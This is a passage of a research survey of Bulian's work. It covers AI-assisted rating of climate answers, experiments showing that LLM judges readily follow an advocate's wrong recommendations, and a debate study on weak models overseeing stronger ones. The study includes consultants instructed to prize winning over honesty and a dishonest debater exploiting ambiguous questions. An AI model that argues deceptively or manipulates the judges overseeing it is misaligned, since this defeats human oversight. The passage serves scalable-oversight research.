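Most of the faults were omissions. In 88% of the ratings of ChatGPT's answers, raters complained that the answer did not say how certain the information was, and in 80% that it lacked detail. They marked the answer as incorrect in only 3%. The team acknowledged that three or four sentences leave little room for detail or caveats, but it also found that models used the limited space poorly. When asked whether we are heading towards an ice age, one model answered no and then discussed heatwaves, rising seas and changes in rainfall. When the team described the rating criteria in the prompt, GPT-4's scores rose from 2.72 to 2.97 for completeness and from 3.77 to 3.92 for accuracy,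 but fell from 4.33 to 4.10 for style.

Raters also judged whether the retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs supported GPT-4's key statements, but this check did not reveal the same faults. Its results had almost no correlation with any of the epistemological scores. The check covers only what an answer includes. One answer, about when the public became aware of carbon dioxide's effect on the climate, had full support from Wikipedia but scored 1.6 for completeness.

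### Did the assistance help or steer the raters?

To measure the effect of the assistance, the team had three groups rate GPT-4's answers. One group had the assistance, another worked without it but had used it in earlier studies, and the third had never seen it.

| Dimension | With assistance | Without, but used it before | Never saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 4.35 | 4.59 | 4.45 |
| Clarity | 4.34 | 4.63 | 4.57 |
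| Correctness of language | 4.38 | 4.66 | 4.74 |
| Tone | 3.26 | 3.24 | 4.35 |
| Accuracy | 3.67 | 3.86 | 4.49 |
| Specificity | 3.13 | 3.43 | 4.41 |
| Completeness | 2.61 | 3.30 | 4.32 |
| Uncertainty | 2.21 | 2.78 | 3.38 |

GPT-4's average score across the four presentation dimensions was about 1.2 points higher than its average across the four content dimensions when raters had assistance, but only 0.4 points higher among raters who had never had any. Either the assistance revealed faults that unaided raters missed, or it led raters who had it to mark down answers that were good enough.

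There is direct evidence that the assistance revealed real faults. The team wrote 30 question-and-answer pairs, each with one known issue, and gave them to raters with and without assistance. A majority of the three raters found the issue in 60% of cases without assistance and 77% with it. At least one rater found it in 83% of cases without assistance and 93% with it. The difference in majority verdicts is five examples, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Because every example had a planted fault, the test could not measure how often the assistance leads raters to see faults that are not there.

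Raters tended to give an answer a higher score when they found the assistance unhelpful, which the team took as a sign that they were thinking critically. This shows that raters sometimes rejected the criticisms, but not that they rejected the right ones.

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 was asked whether the consensus of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is "phoney". It answered no and described the panel's origins and its reliance on research by experts. Some raters saw an AI-generated objection that such a strong defence might seem biased. They gave the answer 2.3 for tone, while raters who did not see the objection gave it 4.6. The team presents the case as a bias that raters noticed only with help, but a reader who thinks the question called for a firm answer could conclude that the assistance misled them.

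The results for raters who had used the assistance before are also hard to interpret. Their scores mostly fell between those of the other groups, and the team concluded that these raters had learned to spot more issues. However, they rated tone as strictly as the raters who were using the assistance. They may have become better at noticing bias or adopted GPT-4's idea of what counts as bias.

Bulian and colleagues acknowledged that models may point out false issues and wrongly convince raters, and that the assistance may help with some kinds of issue but not others. But they argued that raters would miss many faults without it. They called for research on understanding and limiting the unwanted influence, and planned to make this a main focus of their future work. They also warned against using the method to grade individual answers, because the three raters often disagreed. For GPT-4's answers,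 agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.32 for specificity to 0.71 for correctness of language. The team considered the averages reliable enough to compare whole systems.

Five of the team, without Bulian, continued the work on climate answers in *CLINB* (Chen Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025), in which climate researchers and volunteers compared longer answers using a form based on the 2024 one. By then the content had improved greatly. The best models' answers often showed what the team called PhD-level understanding, and were better than answers that experts had prepared with help from a weaker model. But the models invented 10% to 25% of their references. The study also found another way that working with a model can affect raters. Researchers who had spent a long time with text from Gemini rated Gemini more highly, relative to GPT-5, than senior climate scientists did. The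 team suspected that these researchers had become used to its style.

### When the judge is a model

In a small experiment in the 2024 climate study, GPT-4 took the raters' place. Like the human raters, it was stricter with assistance, and its average score for the completeness of GPT-4's answers fell from 4.59 to 2.97. If models are to judge other models with the help of such comments, it matters whether they can tell good comments from bad ones.

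Bulian took up this question with Sotiris Anagnostidis of ETH Zürich, where all the experiments took place. In *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?* (Anagnostidis and Bulian, 2024), they tested three open models as judges: Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), Mixtral and Falcon (40 billion). The judges answered up to 200 multiple-choice questions from each of eight datasets, which ranged from everyday reasoning to graduate-level science.

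Each judge first answered alone. Then a Llama 2 model, the advocate, recommended one of the options, and the judge answered again with this recommendation in its prompt. The advocate argued for every option in turn, right or wrong. The influence score is the share of cases in which the judge chose the recommended option. It includes cases where the judge would have chosen that option anyway, so a judge that ignored all advice would still score 0.25 on questions with four options.

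The actual scores were far higher. With an ordinary prompt in the experiments that compared prompts, Llama 2 scored 0.87 when the advocate explained its recommendation and 0.94 when it did not. Mixtral scored 0.89 and 0.92, and Falcon 0.85 and 0.80. A recommendation without reasons was more effective than one with reasons for two of the three judges.

Anagnostidis and Bulian suggested that an explanation gives the judge a chance to notice bad reasoning. They tested this on school-level maths problems, with random numbers as the wrong options. Llama 2 followed the advocate's wrong recommendation 98% of the time when it came without an explanation, but only 16% of the time when the advocate also had to justify it. This result fits poorly with the paper's abstract, which says that explanations sway the models "irrespective of the quality of the explanation". The maths test is an easy case, since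 a justification for a random number usually contains a visible mistake. On the other datasets, judges resisted wrong advice better where they were already accurate without advice.

The experiments also varied the advocate's stated authority, from a six-year-old child to a university professor, and, in separate tests, its stated confidence. Greater authority and greater confidence each increased its influence only slightly. The size of the judge mattered more. With the same 70-billion-parameter advocate, the smallest Llama 2 judge scored 0.71 and the largest 0.93. Anagnostidis and Bulian had expected this because earlier research had found that larger models were more inclined to agree with whatever a user said.

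Warnings in the prompt had limited effect. When told to ignore outside opinions completely, Llama 2 still scored 0.90 with explanations and 0.84 without. Asking it to be critical of extra explanations and to begin its reply by disregarding them worked better, with scores of 0.76 and 0.62. Training a small Llama 2 model to ignore explanations also worked, but such training can damage a model's other abilities and keeps it from benefiting from good advice.

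Anagnostidis and Bulian pointed out that these results are a problem for replacing human raters with models. A judge that follows nearly any recommendation adds little to the model making the recommendation. Giving the judge arguments for several options at once helped it distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it was still less accurate than when it answered without any arguments. Anagnostidis and Bulian did not expect the findings to apply directly to people.

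In later tests, some newer models were harder to persuade. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) found that persuasion had little effect on DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Zhao and colleagues in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade, the opposite of the pattern in the Llama 2 family.

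Resistance is far from universal, however. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested nine models on difficult multiple-choice questions. The best, GPT-4o, kept its correct answer in only 27% of cases after three rounds of misleading arguments. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* (2026) found large differences among six models. The smallest, Llama 3.2-3B, was usually persuaded at the first attempt, while GPT-4o-mini resisted best. Asking the models to state their confidence made them easier to persuade. Extra training raised GPT-4o-mini's resistance to almost 99%, but the Llama models stayed below 14% even after training on their own failures. The models named in these studies date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

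## The debate study and work on Gemini, 2024 to 2026

In the influence study's main experiments, an advocate argued for one answer at a time, and the model judge usually followed its advice. One possible remedy is to have a second model argue the other side. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this on a large scale in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Bulian was one of the eleven authors, all at Google DeepMind. The paper came out in July 2024, a month before the influence study, and appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year.

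Developers train language models partly by having people judge their answers and then making the preferred kinds of answer more likely. This works only if the judgments are accurate, and once a model knows more than the people judging it, they may reward answers that are convincing but wrong. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a solution. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less capable human judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The hope is that telling the truth will be the winning strategy once training has made both debaters as good as they can be.

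Later theoretical work connected debate to interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power checks the claims of a much stronger prover. Interactive proofs are a topic in complexity theory, Bulian's first field, but the 2024 study is purely experimental.

Earlier experiments had given mixed results. Two studies from 2022 found no significant benefit from debates between people. A 2023 study found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they were GPT-4. In early 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues got better results with model debaters, mainly on QuALITY, a reading test. The debaters could see the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and quotations, which a program checked against the text. The quotations alone helped the judge more than quotations and arguments together, so this result gives little evidence about the value of arguing.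 Kenton and colleagues also considered hiding the story an artificial handicap, since a very advanced AI system would differ from its human judges in reasoning and knowledge as well as in what it had read.

### Protocols and tasks

Every question had two possible answers, one of them correct. The study compared several ways for a judge to choose between them:

- In direct answering, the judge sees the question and the two answers and gets no help. If the question is about an article, the judge may or may not get to read it.
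- In consultancy, one model argues for an answer that the researchers assign to it, and the judge asks it questions. The researchers ran each question twice, once with the consultant arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one.
- In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and the judge reads the transcript.
- Open consultancy and open debate look at what happens when the consultant or one of the debaters argues for the answer that it would itself have chosen.

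Each debate had three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn. In each round both debaters wrote at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. They were instructed to look for flaws in the opponent's argument in the second round and to answer the opponent's criticisms in the third. They could reason privately before each turn, but the judge saw only the arguments.

The study used 128 questions from each of nine datasets, which covered three types of task. Extractive tasks gave the debaters or consultant an article that the judge could not see. These tasks used yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, difficult science questions with an expert's explanation as the article, and the QuALITY dataset. Closed tasks gave everyone the same information and covered general knowledge, mathematics, logic, common misconceptions and the same difficult science questions without the explanation.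 In one mathematics question, the two possible answers are short computer programs for calculating how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. Multimodal tasks used a single dataset of college-level questions with images.

In the main experiments, Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest model in the study, generated all the arguments. For each turn in a debate, it generated four versions and selected the most persuasive. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5, the only one of the four that could process images. The whole study used about five million model calls.

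### Debate against consultancy and direct answering

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on the extractive and closed tasks. The evidence from the image questions is less clear, because the main text describes consultancy as significantly worse there, but an appendix lists that comparison as the exception to the low p-values.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that consultancy is easy to beat. Because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always believed it would score 50%, the same as guessing. The design imitates a worst case of training on human feedback, in which people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The consultants' instructions, unlike the debaters', also included a line saying that winning was the main goal, "not absolute honesty", which may have widened the gap further.

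Direct answering is a harder test, because a protocol that needs a stronger model's help should at least beat having no help.

| Judge | Extractive tasks, article hidden | Closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No advantage for debate | Direct answering better |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Direct answering better |

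The p-value of 0.037 means that if debate and direct answering were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise about 4 times in 100. On the image questions, where Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only judge, the difference was not significant (p = 0.11).

The extractive results show that debate can give the judge information it lacks. But every judge, even the weakest, did better still when it could read the article. Debate is therefore useful on such tasks only when the judge cannot read the source, for example because the source is too long or too technical.

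The closed tasks come closer to the problem that debate is meant to solve. Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges. They thought Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments, while Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no more capable than the judge. They concluded that debate had a small benefit or none. One result just below the usual 5% significance threshold, among several comparisons, is weak evidence for even a small benefit. A small benefit would also be hard to detect with the 640 questions from the five closed datasets, because an accuracy of 80% on that many questions has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

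Changing the debate format made little difference. Judges were about as accurate after one round as after three. Their accuracy also changed little when debaters used their first attempt instead of the best of four, or when the second debater could see the first one's latest argument. Giving the judges six worked examples did not help, and asking them to reason step by step before deciding had no effect or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspected that reasoning step by step led the weaker judges to rely on their own reasoning and ignore better arguments from the debaters.

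They described two of these findings as mildly negative signs for debate. Picking the best of several attempts is an easy way to approximate training, so it should have helped if training will. Extra rounds should also have helped, because the case for debate depends on each side being able to answer the other, and a one-round debate has no rebuttals.

### Why the judge got it wrong

The team read 24 debates on closed tasks in which the strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve came from PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles. In 11 of these, the judge made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not act on it.

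The other twelve failures came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. In six of them the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a reading that suited the assigned answer. In two the honest debater argued poorly, and in two the judge overlooked part of the question. The judge made a logical error in another, and the last was impossible to decide without outside information.

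The sample is small and covers only two datasets, but it suggests that the two tasks need different remedies. On the logic puzzles, better debaters would not have helped much, since the needed criticism was often already in the transcript. Many of the TruthfulQA failures had more to do with the questions than with debate.

### When the model argues for its own answer

The open versions are meant to be closer to conditions outside an experiment, where nobody knows the correct answer in advance and a model usually argues for the answer it judges to be right. The team made them from existing conversations. For open consultancy, it kept only the cases in which the consultant had been assigned the answer Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly. For open debate, it reused the debates and noted which debater had been assigned that answer. The models were therefore not told when they were arguing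 for their own choice.

Gemini Pro 1.5 chose correctly on 88% of the extractive questions, 84% of the closed ones and 71% of those with images. A judge who simply agreed with it would be right equally often, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether the judge can catch mistakes. If the model is right with probability $p$, and the judge's accuracy is $a$ when the model is right and $b$ when it is wrong, the judge's overall accuracy is

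$$p\,a+(1-p)\,b.$$

The model's real accuracy on closed tasks is $p=0.84$, and the accuracies of the two judges in this example are invented. The first judge is right 95% of the time when the model is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong, which gives $0.84\cdot 0.95+0.16\cdot 0.20\approx 0.83$. The second is right 88% and 50% of the time, which gives $0.84\cdot 0.88+0.16\cdot 0.50\approx 0.82$. The first judge is slightly more accurate overall, but it approves about 13 wrong answers for every 100 the model gives, while the second approves 8. If the judge's approval is the reward in training, the first judge reinforces more of the model's mistakes.

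Judges agreed with the model's choice at least as often in open consultancy as in open debate. In open consultancy, they were about equally convinced whether the choice was right or wrong. In open debate, they were somewhat less accurate than in open consultancy when the choice was right, but much more accurate when it was wrong. Overall, judges were more accurate with open consultancy on extractive tasks. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was roughly as accurate with either method, while weaker judges did worse with debate.

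Which protocol is better therefore depends on how harmful an undetected error is compared with rejecting a correct answer. Kenton and colleagues thought that noticing the stronger model's errors was perhaps what mattered most for training, and debate did better on that measure. They also suggested a version in which both debaters choose their answers freely and may agree, since open debate always makes one side argue against the answer the model would have chosen.

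### Stronger debaters

Debate would be most valuable if judges became more accurate as the debaters became more capable. To test this, the team held one-round debates between different models, including two versions of Gemini Pro 1.5, one of which picked the best of four attempts. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings, and the team rated each debater's persuasiveness with an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. The expected probability that debater $i$ beats debater $j$ is

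$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_j-E_i)/500}},$$

where $E_i$ and $E_j$ are their ratings. A debater rated 100 points higher should win about 61% of the time.

Every debater was more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer. More persuasive debaters also made the judge more accurate on extractive tasks, but on closed tasks the debaters differed less in persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy changed little. The effect was smaller and less consistent than in the study by Khan and colleagues, who had also found that the advantage of arguing for the truth grew with the debaters' skill. Kenton and colleagues found at most a slight trend of this kind on extractive tasks and no clear trend on closed tasks.

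The ratings may also be biased. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, possibly because models rate text from their own family higher.

### What the study left open

Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic about debate, but called their results only "weakly promising". Their main caveat is that they did not train any model to debate. The theoretical guarantees apply to debaters that have learned from the judge's decisions, but they instructed existing models to play the roles. Those models had also been trained to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending wrong answers. Training a model to win debates could make it more dangerous when it argues dishonestly, or better at exposing a dishonest opponent.

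The study had no human judges either, and people may find a stronger model's arguments easier or harder to follow than GPT-3.5 does. The debaters were also far from superhuman in many respects. In an online discussion of the paper, the team said it was working on training model judges to be better stand-ins for people.

The comparison with direct answering may have been unfair to debate, because models are trained a lot on answering questions but little on judging debates. Kenton and colleagues expected that some training as judges would help. A reader of the paper was also concerned that the test questions might have been in the judges' training data. A team member replied that the team had probably not checked this in depth, but hoped it would affect all the protocols about equally.

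GPT-4o's poor resistance to persuasion in the later *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* supports the finding that judges are easy to mislead when nobody argues back. Resistance training had uneven effects in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs*, also a later study, which suggests that training judges may work for some models and not for others. These experiments do not settle whether trained judges would make debate better than direct answering, because neither gave the judge an opposing debater and a good judge also has to accept correct arguments.

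### Bulian's part in the study

Bulian is the sixth of eleven authors. A note on the first page, also in the NeurIPS version, marks Zachary Kenton and Noah Siegel as equal contributors. The paper does not otherwise record who designed the protocols, ran the experiments or wrote the text. Its opinions about debate are those of all the authors jointly and cannot be attributed to Bulian in particular.

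On July 8, zac_kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) posted the paper's abstract on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. The post lists seven authors, fewer than the paper, and does not include Bulian, Rishabh Agarwal, Yunhao Tang or Noah Goodman. The shorter list may only reflect who took part in the post, so it is weak evidence about who did the research.

The debate study fits Bulian's other work of the time. The AI Assistance in the climate study also used a model's criticism to help a judge. In one experiment of the influence study, the judge was less accurate when it read arguments for several options at once than when it answered alone. On closed tasks in the debate study, Gemini Pro 1.5 was also less accurate as a judge than when it answered alone.

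### Work on Gemini

Bulian now works at Google DeepMind and describes the work as evaluating and improving large language models. In December 2024 and June 2025, Bulian posted on the social network Bluesky about teaching Gemini to "think", which here means working through a problem at length before answering.

The posts do not show which parts of Gemini Bulian worked on, and Google's technical reports are of little help. *Gemini 2.5*, by Comanici, Doi and colleagues, lists contributors over many pages without giving their individual roles. As of February 2025, Bulian's publication list on dblp ended with the 2024 papers on climate, debate and influence. The June 2025 post is the latest dated evidence of Bulian's work on Gemini.
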